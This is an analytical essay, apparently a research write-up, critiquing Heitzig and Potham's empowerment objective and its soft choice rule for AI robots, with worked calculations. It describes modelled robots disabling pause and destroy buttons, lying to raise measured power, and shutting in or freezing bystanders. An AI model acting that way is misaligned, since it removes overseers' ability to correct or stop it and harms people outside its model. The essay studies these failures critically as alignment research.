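Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether the robot's growing power is a problem when human power grows as well. In the boxes, nobody is worse off by the measure and the switches are harmless, but only as long as the robot keeps behaving as the world model predicts. If it malfunctions or someone takes control of it, 30 switches are worse than none. The measure doesn't count this risk against the gain in human power unless the designers add the chance of corruption to the world model.

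### What is on the list of goals

The designers' list of possible goals can also change what the robot does. Suppose A and B really have 2 bits of power each, but the list splits each of A's goals into two variants, like the tea in red and blue mugs. The robot then measures 3 bits for A and 2 for B. Because the measure is averse to inequality, the robot moves half a bit from A to B, even though A was no better off. Measured aggregate power rises from 1.42 to 1.50, while actual aggregate power falls from 1 to 0.92 (own calculation).

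In the button model, too, the robot's behavior depends on how goals are listed. In 2026 Heitzig and Potham list every combination of pressing and not pressing, so each button doubles the number of goals. In 2025 they added each button as a single goal, so a person with 100 goals who gains a pause button has 101. With the same 1% probabilities, the robot disables both buttons at 6.7 bits of help under the 2026 list but at about 1 bit under the 2025 list (own calculation). The 2025 paper itself puts the limit much higher, with the robot disabling both buttons only if the person would have 100 goals with its help and about one without it. Applying the 2026 paper's equations to those numbers gives about 49 goals instead of one. Whichever list is better, the robot's willingness to be paused should not depend on this choice.

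Goals can also differ in breadth, yet "Be in good health" and "stand on the third tile from the door" each count once. Heitzig and Potham discuss an alternative that counts every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the need for a list of goals, but a robot that fully maximized such a measure would have a strong reason to give people objects with many settings, such as combination locks. A six-digit lock has a million settings. If the world model records the digits and the person can dial any number reliably, owning the lock adds almost 20 bits, about as much as twenty independent yes-or-no decisions about the person's life (own calculation, ignoring delay).

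A coarser world model would leave out the digits, and the designers would probably notice the problem with locks. But they would also have to notice every other object with the same property before the robot found it.

### The bystander in the corridor

In the gridworld experiments that Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first published in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the assistant that served only the user had one of four sets of abilities:

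- It could walk around and push or pull the boxes next to it.
- It could walk around and push boxes but not pull them, so that some moves were irreversible.
- It had no body and could move any box on the grid.
- It had no body, could move any box, and could also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

In the example layout for each set of abilities, the bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives tested. An assistant that could push and pull freed the user from a corner but pushed a box across the only corridor, shutting the bystander in, and never pulled the box back. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. When the assistant could only push, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much, so restricting its abilities did not make it safer.

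Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goal in the push-and-pull layout to create 110 variants. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal lay in the corridor, where the assistant could not block the way with the box. The bystander lost power even when the two people had different goals, so the cause was the narrow corridor, not a conflict over what they wanted.

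The researchers also tried the obvious remedy, an assistant that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 troublesome layouts and showed no significant change in the rest. But compared with an assistant that served only the user, the user was less successful at reaching the goal, while the bystander did better.

Counting everyone removes the harm that comes purely from neglect. An assistant that gives any weight to the bystander has no reason to leave a box in the corridor when stepping aside would help the user equally. But there are still real conflicts in which someone must end up with less power than they could have had, and who that is depends on the formula for adding up people's power.

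Heitzig and Potham's formula would settle some of those conflicts differently from a plain sum. If the user already had 1 bit, a robot maximizing the plain sum would take the bystander's last bit whenever the user gained more than one bit from it, but their robot, with ξ = 1, would not do so however much the user gained. If the user started with no bits and the bystander with 3, their robot would take one from the bystander to give one to the user. Nobody has yet run the corridor experiment with their measure.

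A robot with any such objective also protects only the people its world model includes. Yang and colleagues doubt that a joint objective would work well with many bystanders, since the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. A person whom the robot overlooks, or whose abilities it does not understand, is in much the same position as the bystander in the corridor.

### Whether a gain in measured power excuses the harm

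Heitzig and Potham list many of these effects themselves, including manipulating beliefs, refusing to be destroyed or paused, and redistributing power between people. They argue that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so raises aggregate human power as the measure defines it.

The reply is reasonable for redistribution. Taking a bit from someone with many options to give one to someone with none is a value judgement explicitly built into the measure, and plenty of people would endorse it. The reply is much weaker for the pause button. People want to be able to stop a robot partly because its objective may be mistaken, and a high score on that same objective does not address that concern. As for deception, many people object to being lied to even when the lie helps them attain their goals, and the formula does not account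 for that objection.

The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* favours trying formal measures of empowerment to track whether people are losing power to AI. But it cautions that such measures may not be suitable targets for an AI agent, and the toy situations support that caution.

Some of the harms come from the measure itself. In the two-person game, the lie scores at least 1.5 bits higher than every honest option, and the doubled list makes A look better off before the robot has done anything. These errors can affect the robot's choices even if it doesn't push the measure to an extreme, because the measure already ranks ordinary actions wrongly.

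Other harms appear only as the robot pushes the measure higher. A robot whose help is worth 3 bits leaves the pause button enabled, because the measure correctly scores that above disabling it. If the robot keeps finding ways to be more useful, measured power keeps rising, and somewhere past 6.7 bits disabling the button starts to score higher. A single lock would merely be odd, but a maximizer would keep adding locks throughout the house. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more and more as training progressed.

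## How the soft choice rule works

When the chance of a pause is 1%, a robot that fully maximizes long-term human power leaves its pause button enabled if its help is worth 6.6 bits and disables it if its help is worth 6.8 bits. The two choices score almost the same in that range. Under the soft rule, such a small difference in score barely changes how likely the robot is to disable the button.

### One rule in two notations

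In 2025, Heitzig and Potham made the probability of an action proportional to its disempowerment score raised to a negative power:

probability ∝ c^(−β_r)

The robot works out this number for each available action and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with lower scores are more likely. If β_r is 0, every action on the world model's list is equally likely, and as β_r grows, the probability concentrates on the action with the lowest score.

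In 2026, Heitzig and Potham wrote the rule in bits. Each action has a value Q = −log2 c, which is the long-term power the robot expects to follow from it, and

probability ∝ 2^(β_r Q)

Since c equals 2^(−Q), both expressions give the same number for a given score, but the scores themselves can differ between the two papers. The 2025 score is the expected value of the discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over future moments. The 2026 score raises that sum to the power ρ before taking the expected value. With ρ = 1 the scores agree, apart from a factor γ_r in every action's 2025 score, which cancels out. With any other ρ, uncertain outcomes affect the 2026 score differently, and the odds can differ too.

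In the earlier example, the safe action is certain to lead to 2 bits of long-term power and has a score of 0.25, while the gamble between 0 and 4 bits has a score of about 0.53. With β_r = 5, the first formula gives 1,024 for the safe action and 23.6 for the gamble. The second formula gives the same results from the actions' values in bits, which are 2 and 0.91. The robot therefore takes the safe action about 98% of the time (own calculation).

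### Why only ratios count

Heitzig and Potham derived the form of the rule from a requirement about rescaling. Suppose the designers add a source of uncertainty to the world model that multiplies each person's chance of attaining each goal by the same factor. This change affects all the robot's options equally, so the robot's behaviour should stay the same.

The power rule meets this requirement. When ζ = 2, halving every capability cuts each person's effective number of goals to a quarter. With the other parameters at 1, this makes every disempowerment score four times as high and every action worth 2 bits less. The ratios between the scores stay the same, and so do the odds.

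The softmax rule common in reinforcement learning lacks this property when it uses raw scores, because its odds depend on the difference between them. If two actions have scores of 1 and 2 and the softness parameter is 5, the better action is e^5, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen. Multiplying both scores by 4 makes it about 485 million times as likely, while dividing the original scores by 100 makes it only 1.05 times as likely (own calculations). Rescaling the scores would therefore turn the robot into a near-maximizer or make it choose almost at random, even though no action became better or worse relative to the others.

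Full maximization also passes the rescaling test, as does a robot that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Heitzig and Potham call power laws the simplest way to meet the requirement, and in 2026 they introduced the version in bits as the most common policy of its kind. They do not prove that the rule has to take this form, although they do give such proofs for several parts of the measure.

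The form of the rule would be settled by one further condition, that the odds between two actions depend only on the ratio of their scores, whatever else is available, and vary continuously with that ratio. Let f(x) be the odds of choosing action A over action B when B's score is x times A's. If a third action D has a score y times B's, the odds of A over D are f(x) × f(y). They are also f(xy), because D's score is xy times A's. Since f is continuous, these two expressions can be equal for all x and y only if f(x) = x^β_r for some β_r (own derivation). A designer who accepts these conditions then has only to choose β_r, which sets the degree of maximization.

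Heitzig and Potham also argue that the rule discourages disempowerment in the far future. They say a delay shifts the value of every action by the same number of bits, which leaves the odds unchanged. This is correct when the delay multiplies every score by a common factor, but a harm far in the future usually follows a stretch of ordinary life, which adds the same amount to every score and so pushes the ratios between them towards 1.

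Suppose aggregate power stays at 1 bit forever unless the robot takes a harmful action, which eventually lowers it to 0 for good. With β_r = 5 and η and ρ at 1, the odds in favour of the harmless action are as follows (own calculations):

| When the harm begins | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| After 100 steps | 4.8 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| After 500 steps | 1.03 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

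With γ_r = 0.99, the robot is almost indifferent to a permanent loss that starts 500 steps from now. A full maximizer with exact estimates would still avoid the loss, because any difference decides its choice. A soft maximizer's protection against distant harm depends mostly on a discount factor very close to 1.

### Which differences matter

A gain of 1/β_r bits doubles an action's odds. With β_r = 5 that is a fifth of a bit. The table shows how many times as likely the better of two actions is:

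| Difference in long-term power | β_r = 1 | β_r = 5 | β_r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 1.007 | 1.035 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 bits | 1.15 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 32 | about 1 million |
| 3 bits | 8 | 32,768 | about 10^18 |

The robot chooses with nearly equal probability between two actions whose scores differ by far less than 1/β_r bits, and almost always picks the higher-scoring one when the difference is far greater. Its choices are therefore soft only among actions that it scores about equally. A robot with β_r = 5 behaves almost exactly like a full maximizer when choosing between a good action and one it scores several bits lower.

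In the pause-button example, suppose a robot with β_r = 5 chooses once between disabling both buttons, enabling only the pause button and enabling both. When its help is worth 3 bits, enabling only the pause button scores 0.90 bits higher than disabling both, and the robot enables only the pause button about 96% of the time. At 7 bits, disabling both scores 0.17 bits higher, but the robot still leaves the pause button enabled about 36% of the time. At 10 bits, the gap grows to 2.48 bits, and the robot leaves the pause button enabled about once in 5,400 choices (own calculations). The soft rule makes the robot's behavior change gradually around the 6.7-bit threshold, but a very useful robot still almost always disables the button.

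These odds compare two actions at a time, so the probability of the best action also depends on how many others there are. If 32 other actions are each 1 bit worse, a robot with β_r = 5 takes the best one only half the time.

Other parameters change the softness too. For one person whose power is steady over time, each bit of individual power adds ξ × η × ρ bits to long-term power. With all three parameters at 1 and β_r = 5, an extra bit for that person makes an action 32 times as likely. Raising ξ to 3, which protects a person's last bit against gains to seven others, makes it 32,768 times as likely (own calculation). A designer who raised ξ to increase inequality aversion, but left β_r alone, would therefore also make the system a much harder maximizer. To keep the same softness in this case, the designer would have to cut β_r to a third of its previous value.

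Neither paper recommends a particular value of β_r. The 2025 experiment used 5, while the 2026 proofs about commitments and the pause button assume that β_r is infinite.

### Dividing by the range

The supplement to the 2025 paper offers another rule that passes the rescaling test. It divides each score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores available:

probability ∝ e^(−β_r c / (c_max − c_min))

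Heitzig and Potham's motive was to bound the errors a robot makes when it plans only a limited number of steps ahead. Under the power rule, a small error in a score near zero can change the odds enormously. To get a finite bound, they add a small constant to the scores, so the rule no longer passes the rescaling test exactly. Dividing by the range makes that constant unnecessary, although they still need another one in the formula for power.

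The improved bound nearly halves the required planning horizon in an example with one person, γ_r = 0.99 and β_r = 5, and constants of 0.01 for the scores and 1 for the effective number of goals. To guarantee an error below 1% of the largest possible value, the robot must plan about 2,060 steps ahead under the power rule and about 1,080 under the range rule (own calculation). These are worst-case guarantees, so a shorter horizon may be enough in practice.

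But the range rule handles disasters badly. The best and worst scores always differ by one range, so the best action is e^β_r times as likely as the worst. With β_r = 5, the best action is about 148 times as likely, whether the worst action reduces people's power by a thousandth of a bit or takes away all of it.

A disastrous option also changes the choice among the others, because it stretches the range. Suppose two actions keep aggregate power at 6 and 5 bits forever, and a third would leave it at 0 forever. With β_r = 5, γ_r = 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the probabilities are (own calculations):

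| Action | Power rule, no disaster available | Power rule, disaster available | Range rule, no disaster available | Range rule, disaster available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.3% | 51.8% |
| 5 bits | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 47.8% |
| 0 bits | – | about 1 in a billion | – | 0.35% |

Under the power rule, adding the new option doesn't change how the robot chooses between the first two actions, and the robot hardly ever picks the new one. Under the range rule, the robot picks the new option about once in 290 choices and becomes almost indifferent between 6 bits and 5. The worse the bad actions are, the less the range rule distinguishes between the acceptable ones. A tidier error bound seems a poor reason to accept this in an objective meant to prevent disempowerment.

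### Computing the probabilities

In a small world without loops, the robot can compute everything by backward induction. It starts from the final states, where nothing further can happen, and works back one step at a time. At each state in the 2025 version, it does the following:

1. It works out how each person would act for each possible goal.
2. It averages over those goals and actions to score its own actions.
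3. It turns the scores into probabilities with the soft rule.
4. It uses these probabilities to calculate people's goal-attainment capability, their power and the long-term power of the state.

The 2026 version takes the model of human behaviour as given, so it needs no separate calculation for the first step.

Because of the last step, the robot's measure of a person's capability depends on what the robot will do later, including the bad actions its randomness will occasionally produce. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid situations in which its own mistakes would do a lot of harm.

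Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that opens boxes of switches one after another. Suppose some switches destroy the world, and their share grows from box to box. A robot with a finite β_r has some chance of toggling a destructive switch, so at some point it does better to stop opening boxes. A softer robot reaches that point earlier because it expects to make more mistakes, but it is also more likely to open another box anyway. They suggest using a small β_r to predict the robot's later behaviour and a larger one to choose its actions.

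Suppose the robot can stop, which leaves people with 5 bits, or open another box and then choose between an action worth 6 bits and one worth 0. If it plans and acts with β_r = 5, it expects almost never to pick the 0-bit action. Opening the box is then worth about 6 bits, and the robot is 32 times as likely to open it as to stop. If it plans with β_r = 0.5 but still acts with β_r = 5, it is more cautious because it expects to choose less reliably than it actually will. It expects to pick the 0-bit action one time in nine, so opening the box is worth only 3 bits, and the robot is 1,024 times as likely to stop as to open it (own calculation, ignoring discounting and power during the extra step).

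Larger worlds have too many states for backward induction, so the 2025 paper describes a two-phase learning method. In the first phase, the robot learns from simulated experience how each person would pursue each possible goal. The simulated robot gradually learns to take the action that is worst for the person, because people in the model prepare for anything the robot has not ruled out. This assumption gives the robot its incentive to make commitments.

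In the second phase, human behaviour stays fixed, and the robot learns people's capabilities together with the values of its own actions. It periodically draws new goals for the simulated people, and β_r rises gradually to its final value. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less certain about the second. The robot's choices affect people's capabilities, which affect the scores, which affect the robot's choices, so an error in any one of these can spread to the others.

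A finite β_r limits how much the error changes the robot's choices. Suppose two actions differ by 0.01 bits, and an error of 0.02 bits reverses their order. A full maximizer switches completely from one to the other. With β_r = 5, the probability of the first action falls only from 50.9% to 49.1%. At the same β_r, an error of 0.1 bits in the gap between two actions shifts their probabilities by at most about 9 percentage points (own calculations). This limit is proportional to β_r, so the error affects a softer robot's choices less.

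This protection applies to errors measured in bits. If the learning algorithm estimates the raw score c, an error of 0.01 hardly matters when c is 1, but it is a full bit when it turns 0.02 into 0.01. The power rule is therefore least stable where estimated human power is very high.

Worlds with loops raise a further problem, because the equations may have several solutions. At β_r = 0 the robot's behaviour is fixed, so there is only one solution once the model of human behaviour is settled. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that the robot could follow this solution as β_r rises to make a natural choice among the solutions at higher values. But they doubt that this always works, because of one of their examples about human behaviour.

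In that example, a person can stay in a place that pays a reward of 1 at every step or leave it for good. The value of staying depends on how likely the person is to stay again next time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a rationality parameter of 0.2, three probabilities of staying (about 63%, 93% and almost 100%) are each consistent with the person's expectations. A gradual increase in rationality can also change behaviour suddenly. As the parameter rises from zero, the lowest solution disappears at about 0.29, and the probability of staying jumps from 79% to almost 100% (own calculations).

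### The gridworld test

Heitzig and Potham have published one experiment with the soft rule, the 2025 gridworld in which the robot learned to fetch a key and open a door for a simulated human. The robot learned a table of values for its actions, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and both discount factors at 0.99. During training, Heitzig and Potham raised β_r to 5, starting from 1 according to the main text and from 0.1 according to the supplement. They also gave the robot an exploration bonus that shrank over time. Each of the five successful runs used a different random seed.

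The paper does not state whether the robot in the final runs chose its moves at random according to the soft rule or always took the most probable one. The difference would be large at these settings. Suppose the robot stands at the door with the key, and opening the door would permanently give the human 1 more bit of power, for example by doubling the number of goals within reach. One of the robot's five possible moves opens the door, and the other four change nothing. Because a short delay reduces long-term power only slightly, a robot following the soft rule with β_r = 5 would have only about a 24% chance of opening the door at each step, compared with 20% for a purely random robot. If opening the door added 3 bits, the chance would be about 40% (own calculations).

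A robot that drew every move this way would wander a lot on its way to the key and the door. Heitzig and Potham describe the path it learned as near-optimal, which fits better with a robot that always took the most probable move. If so, the experiment shows that the robot learned sensible values for its actions but provides little evidence about how a soft maximizer behaves.

The calculation also shows that the effect of a given β_r depends on how often the robot decides. Dividing each step into ten smaller ones would further reduce the loss from each delay, so the same β_r would produce more random behaviour.

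The equations value a future state by averaging over the robot's soft choices there, but the supplement's design for a version with neural networks uses the value of the best available action. A robot trained that way would act softly while planning as though it would later maximize fully, so it would underestimate the harm from its own future mistakes. This reverses the cautious combination that Heitzig and Potham suggest for the boxes.

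The experiment also did not compare the soft rule with a full maximizer or test other values of β_r. A full maximizer would presumably have fetched the key and opened the door too, since the measure ranked those actions correctly. The main reason for recommending softness is that it is expected to help when the robot's model or the measure is wrong. The experiment could not show whether it does, because the simulated human behaved as the model predicted.

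The 2026 paper contains no new experiments. Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the whole approach and scalable ways of estimating the measure to a companion paper.

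## What softness costs

Heitzig and Potham treat the choice of β_r as a trade-off between the risk of actions that disempower people by the robot's own measure and the risk of actions that only seem empowering. They don't quantify either risk, but their formulas are enough to work out the first. If all the robot's scores are correct, a full maximizer makes no mistakes, while a soft maximizer loses something whenever it departs from the best action.

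### Ordinary losses and rare disasters

The average loss has a simple upper limit. Under the soft rule, an action worth Q bits has probability 2^(β_r Q) / Z, where Z is the total over all actions. Taking logarithms and averaging over the robot's choices gives

β_r × (average Q) = log2 Z − H

where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is. Z is at least as large as its largest term, so log2 Z is at least β_r times the Q of the best action. A choice among n actions has at most log2 n bits of entropy. Therefore

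(best Q) − (average Q) ≤ log2(n) / β_r

With β_r = 5, the robot loses at most 0.2 bits on average when it has two actions and at most 2 bits when it has a thousand. With a thousand actions, the largest possible average loss is actually about 1.3 bits, when one action is best and the other 999 are each about 1.6 bits worse (own calculations).

This limit applies to a single choice. For rewards that add up over time, *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) gives a similar limit divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the limit is a hundred times as large. This result does not carry over directly, because long-term power is not a sum of bits over time, but it shows how quickly small losses can accumulate.

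An average in bits also hides rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 bits lowers the average by only 0.00002 bits. The robot's own measure is stricter, since it averages the disempowerment score c, which doubles with every bit lost. Suppose the best action has a score of 1 and the only alternative is a catastrophe with a much higher score c. The expected score is then

(1 + c^(1−β_r)) / (1 + c^(−β_r))

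The probability of the catastrophe shrinks roughly as c^(−β_r), while the damage grows as c, so its contribution is about c^(1−β_r). If β_r is below 1, worse catastrophes contribute more, without limit. If β_r is above 1, the contribution vanishes as the catastrophe gets worse. The table converts the expected score into bits lost (own calculations):

| β_r | Alternative is 10 bits worse | Alternative is 20 bits worse |
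|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.0014 bits | 0.0000014 bits |
| 5 | about 10^−12 bits | about 10^−24 bits |

A designer therefore has a strong reason to keep β_r above 1 whenever the robot acts in the real world. The gridworld experiment started training at or below that value, which does no harm in a simulation.

At β_r = 5, a single recognized catastrophe among the options barely worsens the expected score. The single alternative that worsens it most is only mildly bad, about 0.4 bits worse than the best action, and raises the score by 6% (own calculation).

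### The length of the list of actions

The soft rule gives each bad action a low probability, but if there are many bad actions, the robot can still be likely to take one of them. If a thousand actions are each 1 bit worse than the best, a robot with β_r = 5 takes the best one only about 3% of the time (own calculation). Nachum and colleagues call this the main drawback of softmax rules, which include the soft rule, and warn that the resulting behaviour may not be safe to execute.

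The number of actions depends partly on how the designers describe them. Listing an action twice doubles its weight. If a robot arm can put a cup down safely or drop it, and the world model distinguishes a thousand ways of dropping it, the arm will usually drop the cup even if every drop is 1 bit worse.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the same problem for a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers. If ten of them are paraphrases of one another, a softmax rule gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%, even though they are effectively one answer. This happens because the odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available, which is otherwise an attractive property.

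Pitis discusses one remedy, the nested logit model from economics. The designers sort similar actions into groups, and the robot first chooses a group and then an action within it. A separate parameter for each group controls how much extra weight the group gains from having many members. In the cup example, suppose β_r is 5 for the choice between groups and 50 within them. The thousand ways of dropping the cup then count as about two, and the arm puts it down safely 94% of the time (own calculation). The designers still have to decide which actions belong in the same group.

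Nachum and colleagues use a different rule, which gives poor actions a probability of exactly zero. Its worst-case loss stays bounded however many actions there are. But at a softness comparable to β_r = 5, the rule would stop being soft whenever the best action led the next by more than about 0.29 bits (own calculation). It would then always take the best action, and so lose nothing to softness.

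The robot may also have a reason to shorten its list of possible actions. It accounts for its own future mistakes, so each extra bad option lowers the value of a situation. A robot that could commit to never taking the thousand inferior actions would gain almost one bit of long-term human power (own calculation). A full maximizer would gain nothing, because it would never take those actions.

### One person among eight billion

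How much the soft rule protects any one person depends on how many others the measure counts. Suppose everyone has 10 bits of power, and an action permanently takes all of it from one person and changes nothing for the others. With ξ = 1, each person with 10 bits adds 1/1,024 to the sum behind aggregate power, and a person with 0 bits adds 1.

In a world of two people, the sum rises from 2/1,024 to about 1, so the disempowerment score is 512.5 times as high. With β_r = 5, the robot is about 3.5 × 10^13 times as likely to leave the person alone as to disempower them, if the two actions are otherwise identical.

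In a world of eight billion people, the sum starts at about 7.8 million, and the loss of one person's power adds 1 to it. The harmless action is then only 1.0000006 times as likely as the harmful one, so the robot is nearly indifferent to whether it strips that person of every choice. An action that did the same to 1.2 million people would still be half as likely as the harmless one (own calculations).

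A full maximizer with exact scores would avoid all these harms if the alternatives were otherwise identical. But it also protects people only weakly, since a gain of 0.0000002 bits for everyone else would be enough to change its choice. Softness adds the risk that the robot will disempower someone for no benefit.

Raising β_r does not solve the problem. Pitis points out that no axiom determines this parameter and that only its product with the scale of the values affects behaviour. To make the harmless action 32 times as likely in the world of eight billion, β_r would have to be about 27 million. A difference of a millionth of a bit in aggregate power would then produce odds of more than 100 million to one, so the robot would be a full maximizer for almost all purposes.

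More inequality aversion seems a better remedy, but it works only if nobody is already without power. In that case, with ξ = 33, a single person left without power dominates the sum. If a million people already have 0 bits, perhaps because they are in comas or solitary confinement, one more raises the sum by a millionth, and the odds against the harmful action are only 1.000005 to 1 (own calculations).

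A smaller world model would help the people in it, but anyone outside it would have no protection. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham sketched a way to save computation by having several robots each model only the group of people they normally deal with. A robot that counts ten people with 10 bits each would favour leaving one of them alone by more than 10 billion to one (own calculation). When two groups interact, though, the robots are supposed to combine their estimates, which dilutes each person's share again.

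### A pause button left to chance

A similar near-indifference appears in the button model, where the robot decides whether people can pause or destroy it. Take a person who has 100 attainable goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, with each working button counting as one more goal, as in the 2025 version. Let γ_r be 0.99, let the person want a pause 1% of the time and press a working destroy button 1% of the time, and assume that the robot keeps whatever setting it chooses. With β_r = 5, the probabilities are (own calculations):

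| Setting | Long-term power compared with the best setting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both buttons disabled | 0.013 bits lower | 35% |
| Only pause enabled | best | 37% |
| Both buttons enabled | 0.078 bits lower | 28% |

A full maximizer would always enable only the pause button. The soft robot disables that button about a third of the time, even though a person who can pause the robot is better off by the robot's own measure. The robot would need a β_r of about 330 to choose the best setting 95% of the time.

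By the measure, a robot with no off switch is only about a hundredth of a bit worse than one with an off switch. Many people would consider it much worse than that, and the soft rule cannot take their view into account.

With the 2026 list of goals, in which each working button doubles the total, the same robot would enable only the pause button about 80% of the time and disable both about 2.5% of the time (own calculation). If the robot could reconsider at every step, a person who kept trying would soon find the button working, but if disabling it meant cutting a wire, one unlucky draw would disable it permanently.

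### Mistakes over many steps

A robot makes many choices, and an irreversible mistake has to happen only once. Suppose the robot can choose at every step between a harmless action and one that causes a permanent loss, and that its probabilities stay the same. With β_r = 5, the risk builds up as follows (own calculations):

| Size of the loss | Chance per step | Steps until the mistake is as likely as not |
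|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 3% | 23 |
| 3 bits | 1 in 33,000 | 23,000 |
| 5 bits | 1 in 34 million | 23 million |
| 10 bits | 1 in 10^15 | 8 × 10^14 |

A robot that makes one choice per second would make 23,000 choices in a little over six hours. Even the last row is not reassuring for a widely used system, because a million copies each making a thousand choices per second would make 8 × 10^14 choices in about nine days.

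The table assumes that the robot ignores its own future mistakes, whereas Heitzig and Potham's equations include them. Including them makes the robot more careful in some situations but less careful here. If the robot expects to cause the loss later anyway, causing it now makes less difference, so the harmful action becomes more likely. That in turn makes a later mistake more likely.

Suppose people have 3 bits at every moment until the robot takes the harmful action and 0 bits forever after. Let ε be the chance of the harmful action at each step, and let u be the score of the intact world divided by the score of the ruined one. The recursion for long-term power and the soft rule then give two equations:

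u = (1/8 + k) / (1 + k), with k = γ_r ε / (1 − γ_r)

ε / (1 − ε) = u^β_r

With β_r = 5 and γ_r = 0.99, there is a solution in which the robot takes the harmful action once in about 29,000 steps, slightly more often than in the table. With γ_r = 0.9999, that solution disappears, and in the only one left the robot takes the harmful action about half the time, even though it leaves people with no power. The robot's later choices are so unreliable, over such a long future, that holding back now only delays the loss by a step or two, and at that discount factor a short delay is worth almost nothing. The change happens at a γ_r of about 0.9975 (own calculations).

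This creates a dilemma for the designer, because a soft maximizer needs a discount factor very close to 1 to give distant harms substantial weight. In this example, raising β_r to 7 restores the careful solution at γ_r = 0.9999, with one mistake in about 1.5 million steps. A smaller loss or a longer future would require a higher β_r.

Even with γ_r = 0.99, the equations have two other solutions, in which the chance of the harmful action is 0.26% or 48% per step. A robot that works backwards from a definite end finds the careful solution. A robot that starts from the solution at β_r = 0 and follows it as β_r rises to 5, a method Heitzig and Potham had doubts about, reaches the 48% solution (own calculations).

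### Switches that destroy the world

In Heitzig and Potham's example of boxes with world-destroying switches, the robot can walk away from the danger. A softer robot has reason to stop earlier, but it is more likely to open the next box anyway.

To see the size of both effects, suppose people have 4 bits if the robot stops. If it opens the next box, it must then choose between one harmless action, which leaves them with 5 bits, and a number of destructive switches, each of which leaves them with 0. Ignoring discounting and power during the extra step, the results are (own calculations):

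| β_r | Destructive switches at which stopping becomes better | Chance of opening a box with 100 of them | Chance of destroying the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 35 | 22% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1,093 | 86% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 1.1 million | 97% | 0.0003% |

The robot with β_r = 1 gives opening this box a much lower score than stopping, but still opens it about one time in thirteen. The robot with β_r = 5 almost always opens the box, yet it is about 20,000 times less likely to destroy the world. The softer robot plans more cautiously, but this does not make up for how often it takes actions it scores poorly.

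Raising β_r can make the result worse, even by the robot's own measure. Pitis proves that the actual return of a standard softmax agent never falls as β rises, but that agent's objective includes a bonus for keeping its choices open, which Heitzig and Potham's robot lacks. Suppose the robot can stay where it is or move to a place with one action that is 1 bit worse than staying and a thousand that are 6 bits worse. With β_r = 2, it expects to choose so badly there that it goes only 0.1% of the time. With β_r = 3, it expects to choose better and goes 1.7% of the time, and its overall expected score gets worse, rising from 1.030 to 1.049 times the score of staying (own calculation).

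Heitzig and Potham's remedy, planning with a small β_r and acting with a larger one, makes the robot very cautious here. If it plans with β_r = 1 and acts with β_r = 5, it opens the box with 100 destructive switches about once in 275,000 times. If it does open the box, it picks a destructive switch only about 3 times in a million. By leaving the box closed, it gives up the extra bit of power that it could almost certainly have provided safely. With a planning value of 3 instead of 1, it would open the box 95% of the time (own calculations).

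The remedy works here because the robot can stop. If the danger is present at every step, planning with a low β_r can make the robot more likely to cause harm. In the earlier example with a 3-bit loss and γ_r = 0.99, if the robot plans with β_r = 2 but acts with β_r = 5, it takes the harmful action 48% of the time, compared with about 0.003% if it uses β_r = 5 for both (own calculation). This happens because the plan assumes that ruin is practically certain within a few steps, so causing it now barely lowers the robot's estimate of future value. A designer would have to check that the robot can safely escape the danger before relying on this remedy.

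The larger acting value also brings the robot closer to full maximization, which reduces whatever protection softness offers against errors in the measure.

### Exploring when mistakes are irreversible

Heitzig and Potham also favor softness because randomness lets the robot explore and improve its world model. This is a standard argument in reinforcement learning, but it holds only if the robot and the people around it survive the exploration.

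Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* why that assumption is so important. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees rely on trying every possible behaviour, which makes sense only if later success can make up for any error. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

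The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which. If it never tries an unknown action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Softness does not help with this problem. If the two actions look the same to the robot, a soft maximizer and a full maximizer that breaks ties at random each choose the bad one half the time. The soft rule also does not direct exploration toward actions the robot could learn from, because an action's probability depends only on its estimated score. The robot will repeat a well-understood inferior action as often as it tries an unfamiliar one with the same score.

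The measure penalizes uncertainty, which reduces exploration further if the world model represents what the robot does not know. Suppose an unfamiliar action is equally likely to leave people with 6 bits or with none. The measure values it at only about 1 bit, so a robot with β_r = 5 and a familiar action worth 5 bits will try the unfamiliar one about once in a million times (own calculation). This robot is safe but learns little from its own experiments. If the model wrongly rates the unfamiliar action at 5 bits too, with no uncertainty, the robot will try it half the time, so softness leads to exploration mainly where the robot does not recognize the danger.

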